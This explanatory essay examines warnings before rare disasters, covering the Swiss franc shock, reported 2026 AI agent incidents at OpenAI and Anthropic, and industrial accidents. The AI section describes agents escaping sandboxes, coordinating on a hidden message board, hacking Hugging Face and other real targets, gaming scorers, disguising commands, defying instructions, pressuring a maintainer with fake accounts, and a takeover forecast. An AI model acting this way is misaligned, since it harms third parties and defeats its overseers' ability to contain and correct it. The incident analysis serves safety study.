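The European Central Bank's daily reference rate fell from 1.201 francs per euro on 14 January to 1.028 on 15 January. This was a 14% fall in the euro against the franc, equivalent to a 17% rise in the franc. At its peak that day, the franc was up 41%, according to Bloomberg's *FXCM Faces Losses as Swiss Shock Leaves Alpari (UK) Insolvent*.

Many individual investors had bet that the franc would fall, and people considered the bet safe (Gandel, 2015, *Individual investors lose more than $400 million on bad Swiss currency bets*). Someone who bought euros at 1.205 francs could lose only half a centime per euro as long as the floor held.

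American rules let these investors put down as little as 2% of the value of a bet. Suppose a client deposits €2,000 to control €100,000. If the euro then falls by 14.4%, the client loses €14,400, which wipes out the deposit and leaves a debt of €12,400. If the client cannot pay, the broker bears the loss.

| Firm | Reported damage |
|---|---|
| FXCM, the largest US broker for individuals | Clients owed it $225 million, and it needed $300 million in emergency finance |
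| Interactive Brokers | $120 million |
| IG Group | Up to £30 million |
| Swissquote | Set aside 25 million francs |
| Alpari (UK) | Insolvent |
| Global Brokers NZ | Closed |

FXCM had told investors the previous March that its risk controls relied partly on "observed historical market behavior" and might fail in extreme markets. Its chief executive, Drew Niv, had told a magazine that clients borrowed so heavily because "currencies don't move that much."

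### Why the models reported so little risk

Most of these models estimated value at risk, as banks' models had before 2008. A 1% value at risk of €10 means that the model expects to lose more than €10 on only one day in 100. If daily changes follow a normal distribution, the 1% value at risk on a holding of €1,000 is:

2.33 × standard deviation of daily changes × €1,000

The model has to estimate the standard deviation from past prices. One common method updates its estimate every day, with more weight on recent days:

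new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (latest daily change)²

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. With these weights, about 98% of the estimate comes from the latest three months of trading, so by 2015 price moves from before the floor had almost no effect on it. On a day when the price does not move, the last term is zero, so the variance shrinks by 6% and the value at risk by about 3%.

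The reference rate was 1.201 on each of the four trading days before the announcement. The data page for *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models* (2015) shows the model's value at risk falling from €1.79 to €1.59 over those days. The next day's loss was €144, or 90 times the last of these estimates. The model's standard deviation was €0.68 (1.59 ÷ 2.33), so the loss was about 210 standard deviations.

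Danielsson (2015), in *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*, tried six standard methods.

| Method | Value at risk on €1,000 for 15 January | How often the model expected a move this large |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, as above | €1.59 | Too rarely to calculate |
| GARCH, which fits the weights to the data | €1.71 | Too rarely to calculate |
| GARCH with an allowance for extreme days | €2.10 | Once in millions of years |
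| Simple average over 1,000 days | €11.42 | Once in about 10²¹⁷ years |
| Extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the worst days | €13.90 | Once in 109 years |
| Historical simulation, which takes the tenth-worst of 1,000 days | €14.04 | Not calculated |

The last three methods gave higher figures because their 1,000 days of data went back to early 2011, before the floor existed. When Danielsson cut the record to 500 days, all while the floor was in place, the estimate from extreme value theory was one such move in about 4,900 years.

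Danielsson attributes this to the models using only market prices, so their risk estimates fall when a central bank holds a price still. SNB chairman Jordan (2015), in *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate*, said of the same two weeks that the SNB could have enforced the floor only through permanent purchases "of rapidly increasing magnitude". Measured risk was therefore falling while the floor became harder to hold. The size of the purchases required was a better guide to the danger than the stable price.

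The models then went from underestimating the risk to overestimating it. By 19 January, the GARCH model that allows for extreme days put the value at risk at €218, about 100 times its estimate for 15 January. But the franc had jumped because of the gap between the floor and the price that traders would pay without it, and that gap had closed.

### The peso problem

Economists have known of a similar problem since the 1970s. Mexico held its currency at 12.50 pesos to the dollar from 1954 to 1976. Towards the end, peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits, and savers who converted their money back at the fixed rate kept the difference. Anyone studying those years would have thought the extra interest was free money. In August 1976 the government let the peso float, and it soon lost more than a third of its value.

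A "peso problem", a name often credited to Milton Friedman, occurs when an investment's returns look unusually good for years because the rare loss they compensate for has not happened yet. Suppose peso deposits pay 4 percentage points a year more than dollar deposits, and each year brings a 10% chance of a devaluation that costs 40%. The average loss is 4% a year (0.1 × 40%), so the extra interest only offsets the expected loss. But there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of five years without a devaluation, during which the extra interest would look like riskless profit.

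People who sold insurance against a fall in the euro faced a similar trap. They sold put options, which give the owner the right to sell euros at a set price, called the strike price, on a set date. *Financial Markets' Views about the Euro-Swiss Franc Floor* (Jermann, 2016) gives average prices for three-month options over the life of the floor. One type had an average strike price of 1.196 francs and cost an average of 0.48 centimes per euro. Someone who sold one every quarter for 13 quarters would have collected about 6.2 centimes per euro. On 15 January, with the euro at 1.028 francs, the latest option would have cost its seller 16.8 centimes, or 2.7 times everything collected. This assumes that none of the earlier options paid out.

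A peso problem is easier to detect than a risk hidden by an ordinary clean record, because the unusually good return is evidence that other people are worried. A sceptic could therefore have checked option prices to see how much investors would pay for protection.

### What option prices showed

If everyone had been sure that the floor would last, nobody would have paid for the right to sell euros below 1.20. These options always had a price, so some investors had doubts. It is harder to say how strong the doubts were, because an option's price depends on both the chance of a fall and its size. Ignoring interest, if the right to sell at 1.20 costs 1 centime, that price fits any of these beliefs:

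- a 50% chance that the euro falls to 1.18
- a 20% chance that it falls to 1.15
- a 6% chance that it falls to 1.03

Options at several strike prices help to narrow this down, but researchers still have to assume something about what would happen without the floor. They reached different conclusions:

| Study | Assumption | Chance of a rate below 1.20, just before the end | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
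| Jermann | The floor ends and the franc moves to its free-market value | About 20% within three months | Mostly a surprise |
| Hertrich and Zimmermann | The SNB replaces the floor with a lower one | Nearly 50% within three months | Serious doubts from autumn 2014 |
| Mirkov and colleagues | None about policy | Not reported | Markets did not expect it |
| Funke and colleagues | None about policy | 45–50% | Some doubt, especially over longer periods |

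Hertrich and Zimmermann (2015), in *On the Credibility of the Euro/Swiss Franc Floor*, contrast their figure with the SNB's confident statements, but acknowledge that their model implied a new floor of about 1.15, not complete abandonment. Jermann found that the floor's chance of surviving another three months had risen to about 95% by August 2014, then fell to around 80%. A November 2014 referendum on forcing the SNB to hold 20% of its assets in gold seems to have caused part of that fall, because the requirement would have made the floor very hard to maintain. Voters rejected the proposal.

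Mirkov and colleagues looked for a sudden change before the announcement and found none. The range of likely exchange rates implied by option prices was broadly stable, and much narrower than in late 2011. Currency dealers also did not widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, which they might have done if they had expected trouble. One of the three researchers worked at the SNB, but their evidence on dealers is simple and hard to dismiss.

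The estimates near 50% are less alarming than they look, partly because the euro was so close to the floor. Mirkov and colleagues found that the likely future exchange rates were spread almost evenly on either side of the current rate. With the euro at 1.201 francs, that alone puts nearly half of them below 1.20. Funke and colleagues found that the chance of a break rose as the euro approached the floor, and that the exchange rate accounted for 94% of the variation in that chance at the six-month horizon. Their estimates had also been close to 50% in mid-2012, and the floor then lasted another two and a half years.

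Jermann's 20% is probably the more useful figure because that model treats the end of the floor as a separate event. But the data contain little information about a very large fall, since the lowest strike price that Mirkov and colleagues used for 14 January was 1.139, far above the rate a day later. Option prices can therefore support the claim that investors doubted the floor, but they give almost no sign that anyone expected a rate of 1.03.

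### Reserves and reassurances

The SNB's purchases measured the pressure more directly than the exchange rate did, but they were ambiguous too. The SNB bought heavily in mid-2012, and Jermann's estimates suggest that this made the floor more credible, because investors saw that the SNB would keep its promise. Anyone who took the rapid growth in reserves as a sign of collapse would have been wrong in 2012. In January 2015 the signal was much stronger. Business Recorder reports that the SNB later estimated that defending the floor would have cost 100 billion francs in that month alone. But the SNB published its reserves only monthly, so outsiders could not see the full scale of the buying in time.

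Official statements gave even less warning. Swissinfo's *SNB president defends shock move* reports that the SNB had long discussed the conditions for leaving, one of which was a need for larger purchases because monetary policies were diverging. Jordan said of Danthine's interview that "the communication cannot be changed before the decision is made public". Any hint would have led investors to sell the SNB as many euros as they could at 1.20. An official would therefore have defended the floor on 12 January whether or not it was going to end three days later, so the statement was almost worthless as evidence about that week. Investors did give weight to such promises. Mirkov and colleagues counted 14 speeches that pledged "utmost determination" or something equally strong, and found that uncertainty in option prices tended to fall on those days.

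According to the Risk.net article *SNB's Danthine*, Danthine later said it had been "absolutely certain" that the SNB would end the floor, and called traders "narrow-minded" for treating the jump as impossible to predict. His criticism is unfair about when the floor would end, given what he had told broadcasters that January, but fairer about the risk that it would, since the SNB had always described the floor as temporary.

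No public sign of the date passes the five tests for a usable warning, but brokers could have prepared without knowing the date. They knew that the SNB was holding the euro above the price it might otherwise have had, that the policy would end some day, and that the franc had moved 8% when the policy began. A stress test that assumed the floor was gone would have shown that a 2% deposit was far too small. A 15% deposit would have covered the loss at that day's reference rate, though not at the worst prices. Some clients would have left, but the broker would have needed the higher deposit for only one currency.

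## The AI security incidents of 2026

Currency brokers had no public sign of when the Swiss franc's floor would end, but AI developers had far more evidence of danger available in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic keep written records of what their models do in tests, and these records showed models breaking into systems they had no permission to access. Some OpenAI staff saw part of this activity and let the tests continue. Anthropic's staff noticed nothing until OpenAI's problems became public and they checked their own records.

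Both companies were testing how well their models could hack. In these tests, the model works as an agent, running commands on a computer by itself for hours at a time. It has to break into a dummy target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Developers want to measure a model's full ability before deciding how to release it, so they turn off the safeguards used in customers' versions. To contain the agent, they rely mainly on a sandbox, an isolated computer from which it should not be able to reach real systems.

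### Ten weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software from Artifactory, an internal store that many of them shared. On 8 May an agent in a training run could not open some files it needed and tried to reach the internet through the store. The attempt failed but left a stray file there. Four days later another agent left a message on purpose. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

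| Date | What the agents did | What people saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | No response reported |
| 13 May | Others found such notes and added their own, creating a message board | No response reported |
| About 26 May | Some reached the internet, partly with help from the board | An internal team noticed board activity and forbidden internet access |
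| 26 June | Some took administrator control of the store | No response reported |
| 27 June | Some scanned OpenAI's internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | Heavy use put the store out of action | Responders found the takeover, shut the store down and closed the known route |
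| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 to 9 July | Some set up a new board and reached the internet again | No response reported |
| 11 to 13 July | Some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Some took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Another monitoring alert led to an investigation |
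| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study the risks of AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the July message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Most were trying to fool the program that scored their tests, which they thought would check how they had found the flag. The program did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

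### Who knew about the message board

The July clean-up treated the takeover as an ordinary security fault. Responders removed shared passwords, closed the hole and reported it to the store's maker. Rebuilding the store also happened to wipe the message board, which the leaders in charge did not know existed or why it mattered. The clean-up closed one way out but did not change the models' habit of looking for others. Babcock & Wilcox had similarly investigated the stuck valve at Davis-Besse without changing what operators at other plants did.

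Yet other people at OpenAI did know about the board. The internal team had seen it in late May, and according to the technical report, the responders of 27 June traced the network scan to a test that was using the store as a message board. If they understood this at the time, on-call staff knew about the board eight days before their leaders did the clean-up unaware of it. But the report's wording could also mean that investigators worked this out in August.

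Some latent conditions were visible even earlier. The hacking test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, and its creators had said that some might be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). OpenAI had also trained the main model involved to be highly persistent. The company later reviewed the records of one of the model's training runs, which nobody had searched for such behaviour before, and found that out-of-bounds probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had both increased as training went on.

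OpenAI already had AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published with the report, that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because some agents wrote openly that they were hacking real infrastructure. But OpenAI tuned the monitors for its review with hindsight, and testing them on the incident that prompted the tuning will tend to overstate how well they work.

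The alerts of 27 June and 5 July both reached people who could act, so more alerts would not have been enough. OpenAI's change to its rules may matter more. For the most severe alerts, the company now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It has also set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its post says they "should have".

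### A model that OpenAI caught in time

On 20 July, the day it connected its agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI published a much more reassuring account of a different model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal system that was built to work for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had missed.

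In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox and posted them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

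OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can halt them. When it replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. By the time of the post, the model had been back in limited use for several weeks without a serious breach.

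OpenAI took this as support for releasing models in stages and learning from each one. The case is good evidence that careful internal use can reveal faults that tests miss. But internal use worked here because people were watching a small number of sessions and were ready to stop them. In the same weeks, the hacking tests ran tens of thousands of agents with weaker safeguards and no chain-of-thought monitors. Even in the case it caught, OpenAI could not undo the leak. It quickly closed the GitHub post, but contestants had already seen the method, and a string of later records built on it. The leaked method was a training trick and did no harm, but a leaked password might have.

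### What Anthropic found in its old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records two days later, on 23 July. This was an exception to Perrow's view that organisations seldom hear about each other's accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

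An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

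| Model | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | It broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | In four runs it attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and it took user data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed |
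| Internal research model | April or later | It broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real |

The first three incidents consisted of six runs, each lasting between 10 and 34 hours. Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Spot checks would almost certainly have missed all six, so the company needed to search every transcript. An AI model could do most of that work.

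The affected organisations did not report the intrusions either. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the first three, and neither had noticed an intrusion.

Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate was far higher when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 a similar challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, about one in five. At that rate, ten runs would have a 90% chance of showing the problem at least once. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI found no resulting harm. The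 two rates are not strictly comparable because the tests and some of the models differed. But the large gap suggests that Anthropic's low figure mostly reflects how rarely a run combined an open connection with a tempting real target, and that it is a poor guide to how Mythos 5 behaves when that happens.

### A diagnosis that lasted six weeks

In July Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up rather than the models' own tendencies, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic thought this belief was arguably reasonable. The newest of the three models had also stopped on its own, which gave the company "cautious optimism".

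On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of this after rerunning the models from various points in the transcripts, sometimes with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued in most of the reruns. Anthropic could infer little about the odds from one good outcome, just as NASA could infer little about the danger of foam strikes from safe landings.

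The revised diagnosis is that the models reasoned with bias, interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The company still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, so the first diagnosis was more incomplete than false.

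Milder forms of both faults had already appeared in system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes about its models. One model had justified price-fixing in a simulated business after earlier calling it unethical. Another had searched for users' passwords and keys. But Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal that anything this severe was possible. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. Boeing's engineers had the same problem when testing the 737's skin, because a test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

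Anthropic has since built such an exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

Monitoring a model's reasoning can also fail when the model is mistaken about its situation. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had written that nothing around it was real and they treated this as true. Other safeguards, including the classifiers that Anthropic puts on released models, would have blocked the incident. OpenAI's confidence in chain-of-thought monitoring may therefore be justified for agents that write plainly about hacking, but less so for a model that has reached a convenient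 but false conclusion.

### The five tests at both companies

| Sign | Observable | Recorded | Passed on | Readable as danger | Early enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, note of 12 May | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, team's observations in late May | Yes | Probably | Not to the leaders of the July response | Yes | Yes, by six weeks |
| OpenAI, alert of 27 June | Yes | Yes | Yes, to on-call staff | Arguably | Yes, by two weeks |
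| OpenAI, findings of 5 July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by six days |
| Anthropic, January break-in | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by about three months |
| Anthropic, milder faults in system cards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only partly | Perhaps, for the later incidents |

The note of 12 May looks the most sinister in hindsight, but it was the least useful warning at the time. An agent that cannot find a file asks whether anyone has it, and most such notes would lead nowhere. The alert of 27 June is harder to judge. Scanning a network is ordinary in a hacking test, which probably explains why on-call staff were not alarmed. But the scan was in OpenAI's own research network, and a test that has spread there is not working as intended.

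The findings of 5 July pass all five tests. Responders found that agents in a supposedly sealed test had taken control of an internal system, and they understood that this was dangerous. A bearable remedy was available, which was to keep the hacking tests closed until someone could explain how and why this had happened, but OpenAI reopened them after two days. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disabled ExploitGym altogether, stopped all work with the main model and paused part of its training of models intended for release. Delaying one set of tests by a few weeks would have been far less disruptive.

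Anthropic's January break-in fails only the third test, because nobody read the transcript. Someone who read it could have fixed the problem by closing an internet connection, which would probably also have prevented the three later incidents, since all four came from the same partner's tests.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but added that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody yet knew that an early version of the model had broken into third parties' systems in January. METR's statement about public use was still correct, because the break-in happened during a test of an unfinished version, not in public use.

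Customers' use could not have revealed any of these incidents. They all took place in training or evaluation runs without the safeguards that apply to customers, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Anthropic likewise considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack.

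### Who investigates

Most of what the public knows about the warning signs at OpenAI comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises, but the May incidents and the company's own response were outside their scope. The period they examined formally began on 26 June, although almost every transcript they read was from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the scope as 7 to 13 July. Either way, no outsider has examined why the late-May observations led to no action or why the on-call staff let the test continue.

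OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the outside report, though Wijk and colleagues state that they disclosed any other redactions important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but acknowledge weighing the risk that a harsh report would deter companies from inviting investigators in future. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like the NTSB's in air-crash investigations, and suggested that the law should require it after a sufficiently serious incident.

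The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. American nuclear regulators set up their precursor program after Three Mile Island for much the same reason, but they could draw on fault reports that plants were legally required to submit.

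Anthropic has offered more access than OpenAI did. Its agreement with METR, announced on 9 September, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October the company gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its own staff. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is separate from the work under this agreement. It relied solely on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August, and the company had the right to veto publication. The published diagnosis of the four incidents still appears to be Anthropic's own.

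### Whether the next warning will be as clear

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", a term in AI risk debates for an incident alarming enough to change behaviour but small enough to recover from. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, agrees but doubts that there will be another like it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected a few agents to escape separately but found hundreds cooperating. Some gathered information for the others in ways that spoiled their own chances in a test.

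Six months before the attack, the publicly known cheating typically involved one agent altering a test or peeking at the answers. Cotra thinks the attack went more than half the way from there to a full AI takeover. She expects agents to be capable of keeping a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company within about six months, and another jump of that size might lead them to do it. They could then weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models as they arrive. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but Cotra sees no reason why later agents couldn't hide. Companies might also play down what they find.

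The evidence on concealment is mixed. In about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. These were small trials aimed at the automatic scorer, but Cotra notes that they altered records a person might read. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Cotra and OpenAI may both be right if they mean different logs, but an investigator who relied on the wrong set could be misled.

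One reader of Cotra's post listed ways that AI might seize power, such as engineered diseases or a sudden robot coup, and thought most were out of reach in the next six months. Another replied that her six months referred only to the hidden foothold, and that any seizure of power would come later, once companies and governments depended on the systems. This reading matches her revised text. It makes the forecast less dramatic but harder to check, since a successful foothold would by definition be hard to see.

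Another reader questioned whether "rogue" was the right word, because hiding information can help a system that is trying very hard to finish its task. That may describe the July agents better, but it is not very reassuring, since a system with an ordinary task would also have a reason to hide things.

The most practical objection was that OpenAI could have run its tests on machines with no connection to anything else. Physical isolation would have prevented the Hugging Face attack and all four of Anthropic's incidents. It is less useful for agents that need a connection to do their work, and the researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

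OpenAI was also somewhat lucky in how it found out. The alert of 19 July came from agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems and had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face might have traced the attack anyway, because it had found an OpenAI address in its investigation. Anthropic's incidents were much quieter, and the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, although Anthropic found no sign that the model had tried to conceal it.

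## How often rare disasters give warning

Anthropic had a full written record of its model's January break-in, but nobody read it until August. Several older disasters also followed a warning that did no good. The table applies the five tests to the best warning before each loss. It makes the warnings look somewhat better than they were, because they were chosen in hindsight.

| Case | Best warning | Observable | Recorded | Passed on | Readable as danger | Early enough |
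|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Dunn's memo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 13 months |
| Challenger | O-ring damage in the cold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Columbia | Foam loss of October 2002 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Fukushima | TEPCO's 2008 trial calculation | Yes | Yes | To managers, not the regulator | Yes | Disputed |
| Aloha 243 | Boeing's review of the fleet | Yes | Yes | To the airline, not the FAA | Yes | Yes, by five months |
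| Ariane 5 | None | No | – | – | – | – |
| Mortgage securities | Growth in household debt and house prices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as higher odds of a crisis | Yes |
| Swiss franc | The central bank's euro purchases in January 2015 | Only inside the bank | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| OpenAI | Findings of 5 July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by six days |
| Anthropic | January break-in | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

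Five of the eight cases had a warning that passes every test, counting the two shuttle losses as one case and the two AI companies as another. This is a poor estimate of how often disasters give warning, because famous disasters attract long inquiries, which are more likely to find warnings.

### How the warnings failed

Some warnings did not reach the people who needed them in time. TEPCO withheld its estimate of a 15.7 m tsunami from the regulator until four days before the tsunami struck, and Boeing told Aloha, but not the FAA, how badly the airline's planes had deteriorated. The National Academy of Engineering describes how, in the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood its approach instructions near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United alerted only its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made a similar mistake and hit the same mountain,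 killing everyone on board. The accident led to a reporting system that all airlines could learn from.

The Academy's committee put Three Mile Island in the same class, stating that Davis-Besse had not shared its experience with anyone outside the plant. But Dunn's memo had reached a manager at the reactor's maker. As with the shuttle and OpenAI's July clean-up, someone with authority received the warning and underestimated the problem.

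*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from older disasters, describes a more blatant example. Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff found in an internal test that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and a run by depositors destroyed it. A better reporting channel would not have helped, because the test result had already reached the people who ran the model.

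Before the Fukushima accident, the mortgage crisis and the jump in the Swiss franc, the operating record was reassuring. The evidence of danger came from elsewhere: sediment left by earlier tsunamis, banking crises in other countries, and the fact that a central bank was holding the franc's exchange rate steady. Someone had to look for this evidence, and then had the difficult task of persuading colleagues to trust it over their own experience.

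Ariane 4's record could not have contained a warning, because that rocket's flight path never triggered the fault. A long safe record may even make a system more fragile, since fewer small failures mean fewer warnings and fewer chances to rehearse. In 2009 Air France flight 447 briefly lost its speed readings, which disconnected the autopilot. One of the pilots then put the aircraft into a stall from which the crew never recovered. Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017), in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*, argue that automation had kept pilots so far from danger that they had little practice at handling it. They cite an observation that accident rates in the safest industries level off at about five disasters per ten million units of activity.

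### What case studies leave out

Every row in the table starts from a disaster or a serious incident, so the table has the same gap as Turner's evidence. A worked example shows how much the gap can matter.

Suppose that 10,000 organisations run hazardous plants and ten of them will have a disaster in the next decade. Investigators later find that nine of those ten had dismissed a serious safety complaint. If 30% of the other 9,990 organisations (2,997) had also dismissed one, then 3,006 organisations show the warning sign and nine of them, or 0.3%, have a disaster. That is three times the average risk of 0.1%, but the sign is still a false alarm 99.7% of the time.

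The answer changes a great deal if the sign is rarer among organisations that stay safe:

| Share of safe organisations showing the sign | Organisations showing it in total | Chance that one of them has a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,006 | 0.3% |
| 5% | About 509 | 1.8% |
| 1% | About 109 | 8.3% |

In all three rows, nine out of ten disasters had the warning sign, so an inquiry would report the same finding in each case. Yet the sign is nearly 30 times as informative in the last row as in the first. Inquiries seldom check how many safe organisations also had the sign, partly because they aren't funded to.

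A stuck valve or a piece of lost foam was a weak warning by itself, since both had happened many times without a disaster. Dunn's memo was much stronger evidence, because engineers rarely write memos like it.

Hindsight makes warnings even harder to count. Corcoran writes that "we now know" every earlier O-ring leak was a precursor to an explosion. People did not know this as clearly in 1984, when a leak was one of many faults on a complicated machine. But not every warning is a product of hindsight, since Boisjoly and Dunn wrote down their fears before the losses.

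A better study starts with a warning sign and tracks every case that showed it, whether or not disaster followed. The research on financial crises did this, so it could count false alarms. Such counts are rare for technological disasters, although research on workplace safety comes fairly close.

### Heinrich's triangle

In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety, analysed some 50,000 incidents and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. The triangle is associated with two ideas, that the ratio between levels is stable and that small and large accidents share the same causes, so that preventing the small ones will prevent the large. Corcoran holds a version of both and estimates, from what he calls anecdotal experience, that each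 level is about ten times as common as the one above it.

If Heinrich's safety triangle were right, warnings would be plentiful and useful. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) notes that Heinrich's original data no longer exist, and that later studies disagree about both the ratio and the causes. A comparison of several companies published by ASSP, an American association of safety professionals, found that minor injuries were more common than serious ones, but that the ratio varied from company to company.

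The best test uses records from American mines, which must by law report accidents and certain incidents without injuries. In *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), Moore, Yorio and colleagues followed 27,466 mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a fatal accident there in the next. The figures below show how much one more incident multiplied the chance of a fatal accident the following year.

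| One more of these in a year | Effect on the chance of a fatal accident next year | Effect after allowing for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 times | 1.37 times |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 times | 1.01 times (could be chance) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 times | 1.01 times (could be chance) |
| Near miss | 1.08 times | 1.02 times |

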